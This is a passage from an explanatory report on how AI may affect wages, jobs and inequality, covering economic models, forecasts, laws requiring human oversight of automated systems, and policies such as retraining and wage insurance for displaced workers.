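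hourly wage = computing needed for an hour of the person's work × value of that computing in its best other use

In Restrepo's model, average pay is still higher than before AGI, but the labour share of income tends to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. Suppose that 100 units of computing could reproduce the work of the whole workforce. Workers then receive half of the economy's income if it has 100 units, 10% if it has 900 and 1% if it has 9,900. Their pay is the same in all three cases. Fortune (2026) described this as the difference between surviving automation and sharing in growth. Wages also level off while output grows in the data model of Farboodi and colleagues, but for a different reason.

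In their *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe these as predictions for a world with both AGI and abundant computing, so they may not apply to the years before that. But a limit on pay could appear much earlier in occupations that AI can already do. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If the computing that replaces an hour of work costs $20 now and its cost falls at that rate, it will soon cost almost nothing. The last column adds ten minutes of checking by a person who earns $40 an hour.

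| | Computing only | Computing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $20.00 | $26.67 |
| After one year | $1.54 | $8.21 |
| After two years | $0.12 | $6.79 |

An employer has no reason to pay more than this for the same hour of work. As long as a person has to check the result, the limit levels off at a little under $7. If machines could do the checking too, the limit would fall towards zero, as the middle column does.

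Real costs will probably fall more slowly than this. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At 4.7-fold, the $20 would become $4.26 after one year and $0.91 after two. Estimates also vary by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a 24.5-fold yearly drop on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold drop on another. In its own results, the cost of running the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, so a firm that needs the newest model might not save anything.

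Cheaper AI also doesn't necessarily lower the limit in Restrepo's formula. If better software made computers 13 times as productive at everything, an hour of a bookkeeper's work would take a thirteenth as much computing, but each unit of computing could earn up to 13 times as much elsewhere, so the limit on the bookkeeper's pay might not change. The limit falls if AI improves faster at bookkeeping than at other work, or if computing becomes so plentiful that its other uses are worth less.

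### Why jobs may not follow benchmarks

Epoch AI's price estimates come from five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and the group calls them an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that test designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test. The three researchers tried models on work Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models' successors and four other models all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

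AI systems' results can vary widely between tests of paid work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, compares two tests from March 2026. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks that take people about seven hours, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best system met the human standard on 4.17% of projects. Models have improved since March, so both results are probably out of date, but the gap suggests that a firm can't estimate the cost of automating a whole project from the cost of automating its parts.

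Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's newest model almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. The computing for a legal search may cost a few cents, while the cost of replacing the lawyer, who also has to persuade clients and appear in court, hardly changes.

### If capital no longer needs workers

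In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask who would own an economy that needs no workers. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past. If the rich buy more hammers but there are no more workers to use them, each hammer becomes less valuable and each worker more valuable. By investing, the rich therefore lowered their own returns and raised other people's wages.

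If AI and robots could fully replace workers, capital would no longer need labour, and this correction would stop. Suppose one family has $1 million, another has $100,000, and both earn 10% a year. The richer family reinvests 80% of its return and the other reinvests 20%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 2% a year. After 50 years, the richer family has about 174 times as much wealth as the other, up from ten times. In his summary of the essay, Patel expects the descendants of today's most patient and skilful AI investors to end up owning almost everything.

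The argument that wages could fall permanently depends on machines replacing people completely. In Korinek and Suh's model, the labour share can approach 100% if even a slowly shrinking set of human tasks remains and investment outpaces automation. So the same huge stock of machines could make either workers or owners rich, depending on whether people still do a small amount of the work that is hardest to automate.

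Fortunes may also be lost. Piketty allowed for wars and spendthrift heirs, and in the model by Moll and colleagues such losses stop inequality at the top from growing forever, though it settles at a higher level. Returns on machines could also fall if land or energy became scarce, but the owners of land or energy would get the income, which would hardly help people who own neither. Trammell and Patel could be right about concentration even if most people became richer in absolute terms. Public ownership or taxes could change the outcome too, and Piketty's prediction assumed no strong redistribution.

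### Reasons wages might hold up

Optimists often point to bottlenecks. If machines do nine steps out of ten, the tenth becomes more valuable, as it does for the analyst in Gans and Goldfarb's example. Today, many of the remaining steps are specifying the work and checking the result. If AI could supervise AI reliably, people would no longer need to do these steps, and only other bottlenecks would protect pay, such as physical work that robots can't do or a law that requires a person's signature.

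Demand for human service should hold up much better when supervision is automated. Some people will want a human therapist, priest or musician however good the machine is. Tawil reports the argument that richer customers will spend more on such services, and on crafts and hospitality. But this sector may be too small to keep wages up. If people spent 15% of their income on work that only humans may do, and no other paid work remained, the labour share would be 15%. By the wage formula, output per worker would then have to be four times as high to keep pay where it was with a labour share of 60%. That is possible in an economy with AGI, but not if output grows slowly. Korinek and Suh also note that the preference for humans could weaken if robots became hard to tell apart from people, or if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones.

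Under comparative advantage, an employer gains by hiring a person for work that a more capable worker could do better, if the more capable worker's time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose an hour of computing could produce $500 worth of drug research or do ten hours of bookkeeping. Using it for bookkeeping costs $50 per hour of work replaced, so a human bookkeeper can earn up to $50 an hour. If computing becomes so plentiful that another hour of drug research is worth only $50, the bookkeeper can earn no more than $5 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people have useful work, but not that it pays enough to live on. This is the same result as Restrepo's limit on pay, and it depends on how scarce computing is. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, more than ten times the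 number of employed Americans. Automated supervision would weaken the protection further, because a shortage of human supervisors now helps keep computing from doing more of people's work.

New tasks helped offset automation for most of the last century. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, and cites a study of Finnish firms that increased employment by 23% after adopting industrial machinery, because they used it to make new products. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine existing abilities in new ways. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what an AI model should do, drafts instructions for it, and reads and judges the result. A machine that can do each of these steps can do the new job from the start. Several of the new roles that optimists expect soon, such as quality assurance and monitoring models, are forms of supervision, so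 they would be among the first automated if AI could supervise. New work would last longer if customers want a person to do it or if it involves tasks that robots do poorly.

Organisations also change slowly. Factories took more than 40 years to reorganise around electricity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In Korinek and Suh's model, a delay gives investment time to catch up, which could lead to steady growth instead of a collapse in wages. But if machines could check each other's work, firms would lose one of their best reasons for moving slowly, and new firms with hardly any staff could take customers from older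 ones that hadn't reorganised.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts range from almost no effect to the loss of most jobs. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The result is the total rise in productivity over the decade. Acemoglu got the 4.6% by using Svanberg and colleagues' finding that replacing people was worthwhile for only 23% of the pay for vision tasks. He took the savings from early experiments with tools that assist people. The estimate is mostly of historical interest, since agents now do work that those tools could not. With 40% of tasks and a saving of 50%, the same formula would give a 20% rise. The formula doesn't show whether wages would rise with productivity.

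Most of the other forecasts in the table come from Tawil's paper.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist, in 2024 | Productivity rises by 0.66% in total | Ten years |
| Academic economists in a recent survey | AI improves a lot, but the economy is not dramatically different | By 2030 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | Transformative effects arrive slowly | Decades |
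| Marc Andreessen, investor | Record growth in jobs and wages | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs | One to five years |
| Office of Senator Bernie Sanders | AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs | Ten years |

These forecasts are about different things. Amodei's is about displacement, and some displaced people would find other work, though he has said he would bet against new jobs fully making up for the losses. In the ADP data, the shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% by June 2026, well below half. The 100 million jobs in the Sanders estimate are about 60% of current American employment. Amodei and Andreessen both have money in AI but disagree, so their financial interests can't fully explain their predictions.

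Tawil sorts forecasters into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace much office work within about a decade, the patient expect gradual change over several decades, and the excited expect AI to create more jobs than it removes. The alarmed and the patient disagree about how soon AI will be reliable enough for firms to use it widely. The alarmed and the excited may agree about the technology but disagree about whether people will do the work it creates.

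Both disputes depend on how long machines will need people to check their work, adapt it to a firm and do whatever they can't. The patient and many of the excited assume that this need will last for decades, while the alarmed assume that it will shrink along with the need for other human work. Tawil points out that the camps could be right one after another, if slow adoption lasted until a breakthrough removed the main obstacles. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages can rise in the early years of automation and collapse later, so rising pay in the next few years would not settle the argument.

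## Should the law require human control or slow automation?

If wages depend partly on how long machines need human supervision, a government could legally require supervision even after the machines no longer need it. Several governments already require people to supervise autonomous systems or approve their decisions. Most of these rules aim to protect safety or individual rights, and any effect on jobs is incidental.

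### Drivers and remote operators

The bills that come closest to protecting jobs concern trucks. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills that would have required a trained person aboard any driverless truck heavier than about 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, supported them for the sake of both safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills.

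California has since moved the other way and now lets companies test and operate heavy driverless trucks if they have a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to get test permits and that the Teamsters sued the Department of Motor Vehicles over the new rules. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to deployment. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in driverless taxis.

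Federal regulators are focusing on the vehicles themselves. The Trump administration is developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Regulators are also considering whether fully driverless vehicles still need a steering wheel (Huang, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, 2026). The transport department's September strategy includes driverless-truck rules and freight corridors across state lines (Lockridge, *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, 2026). If federal rules overrode state ones, a state could no longer require a human operator on its own.

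Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he was working on a federal bill to set standards for the location, qualifications and connection delays of the remote operators who help driverless cars, and to make companies report on the operators' work. His stated concern is safety. Even a rule that every operator must work in the United States would move only about 150 of Waymo's jobs from the Philippines, and would not bring back any driving jobs.

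### China's ratio of one to three

The earlier comparison of taxi staffing used a hypothetical law requiring one operator for every three cars. China has a similar rule. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a driver or safety officer aboard every autonomous bus and, in principle, every autonomous freight truck. Fully autonomous taxis may use remote safety officers instead if the city government approves, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. The guidelines give safety as the reason and do not mention drivers' jobs.

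In practice, companies have moved well beyond the ratio. On its *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai said it was confident it would have one remote assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of that year. The ministry does not appear to have formally changed its ratio. The two ratios may cover different jobs, because the guidelines expect a safety officer to be able to take control of the car, while Pony.ai's assistants only send it guidance.

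The guidelines are even stricter if read literally. They allow remote staff only for "fully" autonomous taxis, which in China's official classification means cars that can drive anywhere (Level 5). Commercial robotaxis are Level 4, or "highly" autonomous, and the guidelines require a safety officer aboard. Cities have still approved them without one. Shenzhen has gone further and revised its own law. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) describes the new version, in force since July.

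Enforcing the ratio would require far more remote workers. Wong, in *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that by 2035 China will have 3.1 million robotaxis and each remote worker will support 26 vehicles, up from six now. At that level, China would need about 120,000 remote workers. Requiring one for every three vehicles would raise the number to more than a million, and to several times that if the law counted only staff on duty, since covering one post around the clock takes at least four people.

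Worry about jobs may have slowed China's robotaxi approvals once. Policy in Beijing and Guangzhou slowed for almost half a year after Apollo Go's expansion in Wuhan set off a public debate about drivers' livelihoods, according to an AI-generated digest of Zhai's *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing* (2025). This evidence is weak, but the 2026 pause clearly had a different cause. China stopped issuing new licences in April after Baidu's outage in Wuhan and has since resumed in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. Pony.ai and WeRide still added hundreds of cars this year, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). National standards that take effect in July 2027 will include a mandatory override that deactivates the system (CNA, *China draws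 up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), which preserves human control without requiring a company to employ anyone.

### Machines that decide about people

European law has limited automated decisions about individuals since the 1990s. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced an older directive in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as being refused a job. Exceptions include decisions the person has explicitly consented to, but even then they can usually ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a lender cannot avoid the rule by having a person merely pass on the result.

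The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that select job applicants, allocate tasks or help decide whom to dismiss. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. A separate directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

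American rules are patchier. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. From January 2027, the state's separate privacy rules will require businesses to notify people when software replaces human judgment in decisions such as hiring, and often to let them opt out or appeal to a person.

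All these rules protect the person an automated decision is about. They keep some reviewers employed, but they mostly don't cover AI agents that write code or answer customers. The reviewing may also be superficial. An employee who approves 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the required oversight, so the requirement can make a faulty system look acceptable.

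### Notice of layoffs, and the courts

Layoff rules address job loss directly, though most only require employers to disclose information. New York State requires employers with at least 50 full-time workers to give 90 days' notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 its form has asked whether automation contributed. Reporters who checked the filings during the first year found that no employer had said yes. Yet employers often blame AI for the job cuts that Challenger counts. Companies may find it easier to mention AI to investors than on a form that officials could check.

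A notice law also misses jobs that disappear when managers don't replace people who leave. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a federal bill that tries to cover these losses. It would require large companies to report every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left empty. The last number would be the most useful and the hardest to verify, since only the company knows whether it would otherwise have filled the post.

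Chinese courts have done more than require notice. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of Zhou, a quality supervisor who checked the output of language models until the models took over that work too. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay.

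Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to perform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that adopting AI was not such a change, unlike a relocation or a merger, and that another job at 40% less pay was not a reasonable offer. In an earlier Beijing case, an arbitration panel ruled for a map data collector, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI and was shifting the risk onto its employee. Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, reports that legal scholars welcomed the Hangzhou ruling as China's leaders push for industry to adopt AI widely.

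Both decisions leave companies free to automate but make it more expensive to dismiss the person who used to do the work, who may be too old or too specialised to find another job easily. The cost falls only on firms that already employ people, so a firm that expects to automate has a reason to avoid hiring. The American payroll data already suggest that firms adjust mainly by hiring fewer young people, and strong protection against dismissal could push more of the loss onto them. Most American employers don't face this cost, because they can dismiss staff for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory.

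### The economic case for going slower

Economists usually prefer to let automation proceed and compensate the people who lose. Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality, because displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can't borrow much while they do.

For example, suppose automation cuts a worker's income by $15,000 a year for two years and then, because the economy is more productive, raises it by $5,000 a year for the next ten. The table shows the present value of these changes at two interest rates.

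| Interest rate | Loss in the first two years | Later gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $27,900 | $35,000 | +$7,100 |
| 20% | $22,900 | $14,600 | −$8,400 |

Someone who could borrow at 5% would come out ahead, but someone with only a credit card at 20% would not, because the gain comes too late to pay this year's rent. Firms decide how fast to automate using something like the 5% rate their investors face, so they automate faster than the displaced workers would choose. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government therefore improves efficiency by slowing automation with a tax while workers are still moving.

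The paper makes clear that this is a second-best argument. If the government could get enough money to displaced workers while they look for work, there would be much less reason to slow automation. The argument also concerns only the speed of automation, so it does not support a permanent ban. It assumes that there are better jobs to move to, which full automation would make doubtful.

Training provides another reason. Suppose employing a beginner costs a firm $40,000 more than using an agent, and the experience later makes that person worth $100,000 more to whichever firm employs them. If the firm expects to keep only three beginners in ten, it gets back at most $30,000 on average for each one it trains, so it uses the agent. Beginners could accept lower pay in return for the training, but many can't afford to, for the same reason that displaced workers can't wait for a later gain. The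 benefit of trained staff is real, but nobody has measured how much of it firms are now giving up. An operator law would do little to preserve training, since a person who watches a truck drive itself gets hardly any practice at driving.

### What restrictions cost

If the law requires an operator aboard a driverless truck, the firm still has to pay a wage. If the operator also counts as a driver under federal rules, the truck can travel for only 11 hours before the operator has to rest, whereas it might run for 20 without a person. Restrictions on automation cost least where the machine is only slightly better than the worker it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect automation to do least for wages in those same cases. Customers lose more from a restriction when automation would save more.

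Safety is the strongest objection to requiring a person aboard driverless cars. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The requirement would make driverless cars more expensive, so more people would ride with human drivers. The argument is weaker for driverless trucks, which have a much shorter record. Driverless fleets can also fail in a way that human drivers don't, as Baidu's cars did in Wuhan.

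Whether firms would move elsewhere to avoid such a law depends on the work. Taxi rides have to take place where the passengers are, but a developer can choose where to test its vehicles. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in Texas in 2025, while California still barred heavy driverless trucks. Office work is even easier to move. If one country required a person to approve every insurance decision, a firm abroad could use AI agents to do the work and undercut domestic firms, unless the rule also covered foreign firms serving that country's customers, as the EU's AI Act is designed to do.

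Restricting autonomy also reduces both output and inequality, as in Ide and Talamàs's model, where much of the lost output would have gone to the owners of computers. A government that could tax and redistribute that income would therefore have little reason to forbid autonomy, but one that couldn't might reasonably accept lower output.

### Could governments steer the technology instead?

Some economists would rather change which systems get built. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that markets can produce too much automation. If a firm pays a worker $30 an hour, the worker's next-best job pays $20, and a machine does the work for $25, the firm gains $5 an hour by switching but the worker loses $10. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose public funding for research on tools that make workers more valuable, and a government centre of AI expertise that could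 evaluate such tools before schools and hospitals buy them.

Klinova and Korinek put more of the responsibility on developers. If society regards mass displacement as a normal side effect of innovation, workers have to retrain and taxpayers have to support them, but if displacement is an ethical wrong, like algorithmic discrimination, developers should try to avoid it. Klinova and Korinek therefore give developers a list of questions to ask about a product: who loses work and where, who gains it, and how demand changes for the company, its suppliers and its competitors.

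Their example of driverless grocery vans shows how hard these questions would be for a regulator. The vans replace couriers, which is a reason to discourage them, but cheaper delivery might also persuade many households that now do their own shopping, unpaid, to pay someone to pick their groceries. Suppose each order takes a picker 30 minutes and a courier 20. With couriers, 100 orders create 5,000 minutes of paid work. Without them, the same amount of paid work takes 167 orders. The vans therefore create more work than they remove, in jobs that need similar skills, only if orders rise by more than two thirds. A regulator would have to predict how much orders would rise before anyone had bought a van.

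An advisory tool can also reduce employment, as when a 10% productivity gain lets a firm employ fewer people. Klinova and Korinek warn that some firms already use the language of "augmenting" workers in promotional material, and their own framework gives only the direction and rough size of effects. The framework is probably good enough to guide research grants, where a mistake wastes some money, but it isn't good enough for licensing, where a mistake could block a useful product or approve a harmful one because of its label.

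### Making firms pay for unchecked mistakes

Liability requires less of a regulator because courts assess harm after it happens. In the earlier example, an agent does a one-hour task for $2 and gets it wrong one time in ten, and each unnoticed failure causes $300 of damage. The table compares what a firm would choose under three rules.

| Rule | Firm's cheapest choice | Cost including all damage | Human time per task |
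|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays $50 of the damage | Nobody checks | $32.00 | none |
| Firm pays all of the damage | A second AI flags doubtful results for a person | $10.50 | under 7 minutes |
| Law requires a person to check every result | A person checks everything | $12.67 | 16 minutes |

Full liability has the lowest total cost, and it preserves some human work because somebody has to review what the second AI flags. A compulsory human check preserves more than twice as much work but costs $2.17 more per task. That may be worth paying to keep jobs, but only if the person actually checks. If the employee approves everything without reading it, the firm pays the wage and the customer still bears much of the damage.

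The EU is moving towards stricter liability. Under one directive, manufacturers of defective software must compensate people for injury and damaged property even if nobody proves they were negligent. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused insurance claim. Other gaps are harder to close, since some mistakes take years to appear and a small firm may go bankrupt before it pays.

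No court would count a lost job as damage under such a law, so liability can't replace rules meant to protect employment. Liability keeps people involved for as long as they are worth their cost as checkers. In the second row, an AI checker that raised no false alarms would cut the human time by 27 seconds, and an agent that failed half as often would cut it by nearly half. A legal ratio of one person to three cars, by contrast, would stay the same until the government changed it or, as in China, stopped requiring it.

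## What helps workers who are displaced?

People who lose a job in a mass layoff tend to earn 5–30% less afterwards than similar people who kept theirs, and the gap can last for up to 20 years. For someone who earned $50,000, a 15% loss over 20 years comes to $150,000, or three years' pay. The estimates differ partly because researchers have studied different workers and periods. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling Pennsylvania firms in the early 1980s still earned about 25% less six years later. Davis and von Wachter found that American men lost 1.4 years' earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and twice as much if it was above 8%.

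Losing a job can also damage people's health. Sullivan and von Wachter found that among Pennsylvania men who had held their jobs for a long time, death rates were 50–100% higher than normal in the year after a layoff. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) also cites research in which the children of displaced workers got less education.

Much of this evidence comes from factory workers and recessions, and office workers displaced by AI may cope better. According to *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations are better equipped than average to manage a job change. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to cope.

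### Retraining

David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, combined 56 randomised American trials of job training in a 2026 review for Anthropic. The trials offered places at random, which separates the effect of training from the motivation of the people who want it. On average, an offer raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year. Each place cost about $13,000, and the government recovered more than half of that through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments.

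At those rates, training 100 people costs $1.3 million and puts two or three more of them in work. An extra $1,000 a year replaces less than a seventh of the $7,500 a year the worker in the earlier example loses. Most participants were young or on low incomes, according to Workshift, a news site about education and work, and they trained for about six months for jobs such as nursing aide or welder. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how much training would help someone like a laid-off accountant.

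Sector programmes do much better. They work with employers in one growing field, screen applicants and train them for jobs those employers need to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants' earnings rose by 12–34%, mostly because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations. But attempts to copy the best programmes have often failed, and building relationships with employers can take years. The gains also apply only to people who pass the screening.

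The most optimistic estimate for workers in AI-exposed occupations comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1.9 million periods of training under the main federal workforce programme. It compares trainees with similar people who received only help with job searches. For people from highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from trainees moving into less exposed work.

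That is $12,000 a year, twelve times the average in the randomised trials. Matching can't account for everything that makes someone choose training, such as ambition or a job already lined up, so the true effect is probably smaller. The first version of the study also found that the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. If AI reduced demand for workers generally, retraining might raise earnings by much less.

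In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) studied 23 million records from the same federal programme. Only about 5% of participants received any training, 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to the same occupation. Among those who trained, the most common new job was driving a heavy truck, at 16%. Driverless trucks already haul freight in Texas, so some of these people may have to retrain again. Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine each job was, which indicates reasonably well which jobs are exposed to older automation, but not which are exposed to AI.

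Training also takes time to pay off. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) reports that students earned less during the course but made lasting gains afterward, mainly because more of them had jobs. Someone with rent to pay may not be able to wait for those gains.

### Topping up lower pay

Wage insurance gives people a temporary top-up if they take a job that pays less than the one they lost. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs because of foreign trade. The government paid up to half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years:

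yearly payment = ½ × (old wage − new wage)

Payments could total no more than $10,000, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive used records for 76,500 people to compare workers just above and just below the age limit of 50. Because other rules, such as those for disability benefits, also change at 50, they subtracted the difference between the same age groups at firms whose applications to the programme the government had refused. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, excluding the top-up, while workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 in total.

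A top-up can pay for itself. Suppose someone who used to earn $50,000 can take a job at $40,000 now, or collect benefits of $400 a week for six months and then take a job at $43,000.

| Income over four years | Take the job now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $160,000 | $150,500 |
| Unemployment benefit | none | $10,400 |
| Total without wage insurance | $160,000 | $160,900 |
| Wage insurance | $10,000 | $7,000 |
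| Total with wage insurance | $170,000 | $167,900 |

Without the top-up, the person would be slightly better off financially by waiting. The top-up leads them to take the job now, so the government spends $10,000 on it instead of $10,400 on benefits, and collects tax on $9,500 more in wages. Some people would have taken the lower-paid job anyway, so the government gains nothing by paying them, but Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that the programme as a whole still saved the government money.

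The advantage faded to zero after four years, so wage insurance mostly got people back to work sooner. Part of the early difference may also exist because the comparison group's main alternative was compulsory training, and people in full-time classes can't take full-time jobs. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and training had similar long-run effects. Eligible workers were also no more likely to change industry, which could be a problem if AI keeps taking over work in the industry they return to.

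The rules of wage insurance matter a lot. A Canadian trial offered a more generous top-up of 75%, but people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few qualified. Germany required workers aged 50 and over to apply before starting the new job, and take-up stayed low even after researchers told people about the scheme. The American limit of $50,000 would exclude an analyst who went from $90,000 to $60,000, the kind of loss AI might cause. Covering millions of people could also weaken the effect, because they would compete for the same vacancies.

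A scheme limited to jobs lost to AI would have to establish the cause of each layoff, and New York's layoff form shows how hard that is. Insuring any displaced worker would be simpler. Robert Litan, who was proposing wage insurance in the 1980s, published a costed plan for broader help in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026).

### Longer benefits and shorter hours

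Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Paying them for longer supports people while they look for a job, but may also make them search less urgently. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender measured this in Germany, where the length of eligibility depended on a person's exact age. Each extra month of eligibility lengthened people's time out of work by roughly a tenth of a month, and each month out of work lowered their next wage by about 0.8%. Six more months of eligibility would therefore add about 18 days without work and lower the next wage by about 0.5%. These effects are fairly small compared with the extra support, which would be worth up to $10,400 a person at $400 a week.

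Wage insurance helps only if there are jobs to take, so the best tool depends on how many vacancies there are. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes Anthropic's proposals for wage insurance while unemployment is around 5%, and automatic, longer unemployment benefits if it reaches 10%.

Under short-time work, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Giupponi and Landais found that Italian firms using the scheme after the 2008 financial crisis cut hours per employee by about 40% and kept correspondingly more staff. But when demand stayed low, the subsidies kept workers in weak firms and slowed the growth of stronger ones.

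Automation is usually a lasting change, so short-time work suits it badly. If software takes over a fifth of the work of a thirty-person support team, that work won't come back after a year. The scheme could still help if about six people leave the team in an ordinary year. A year of shorter hours could then let the employer cut six jobs without layoffs by not replacing the people who leave, though future applicants would have fewer openings.

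### People who never got the job

All of these tools except training depend on having had a job. A graduate who can't find a first job has no previous wage to top up or hours to shorten, and usually hasn't worked long enough to qualify for unemployment benefit. Large American firms have mostly reduced junior office jobs by hiring fewer people, so the best-tested tools would not reach many of those affected.

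Workshift describes a paper by Rachel Lipson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, that separates the reasons young people might not find work: they may lack skills, employers and applicants may not find each other, there may be too few jobs, or beginners may cost employers more than they produce. Training addresses only the lack of skills. If beginners cost too much, a subsidy for employers is a more direct solution.

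One reason to subsidise first jobs is that they also train workers. A former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia compares them to hidden apprenticeships in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (Harker, 2026). Matt Sigelman of the Burning Glass Institute makes a similar argument, according to Washington Monthly.

American Compass, a conservative think tank, supports paying employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position. That would just cover the loss for the firm in the earlier example, which expected to lose $10,000 on each beginner it trained. But the government would also pay for trainees whom firms would have hired anyway. If a firm would have taken 80 trainees and takes 100 because of the subsidy, the government spends $1 million to add 20 places, or $50,000 each. That may be worth paying if the experience adds $100,000 to the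 value of a person's work, though most of the money would go toward trainees the firm already planned to hire.

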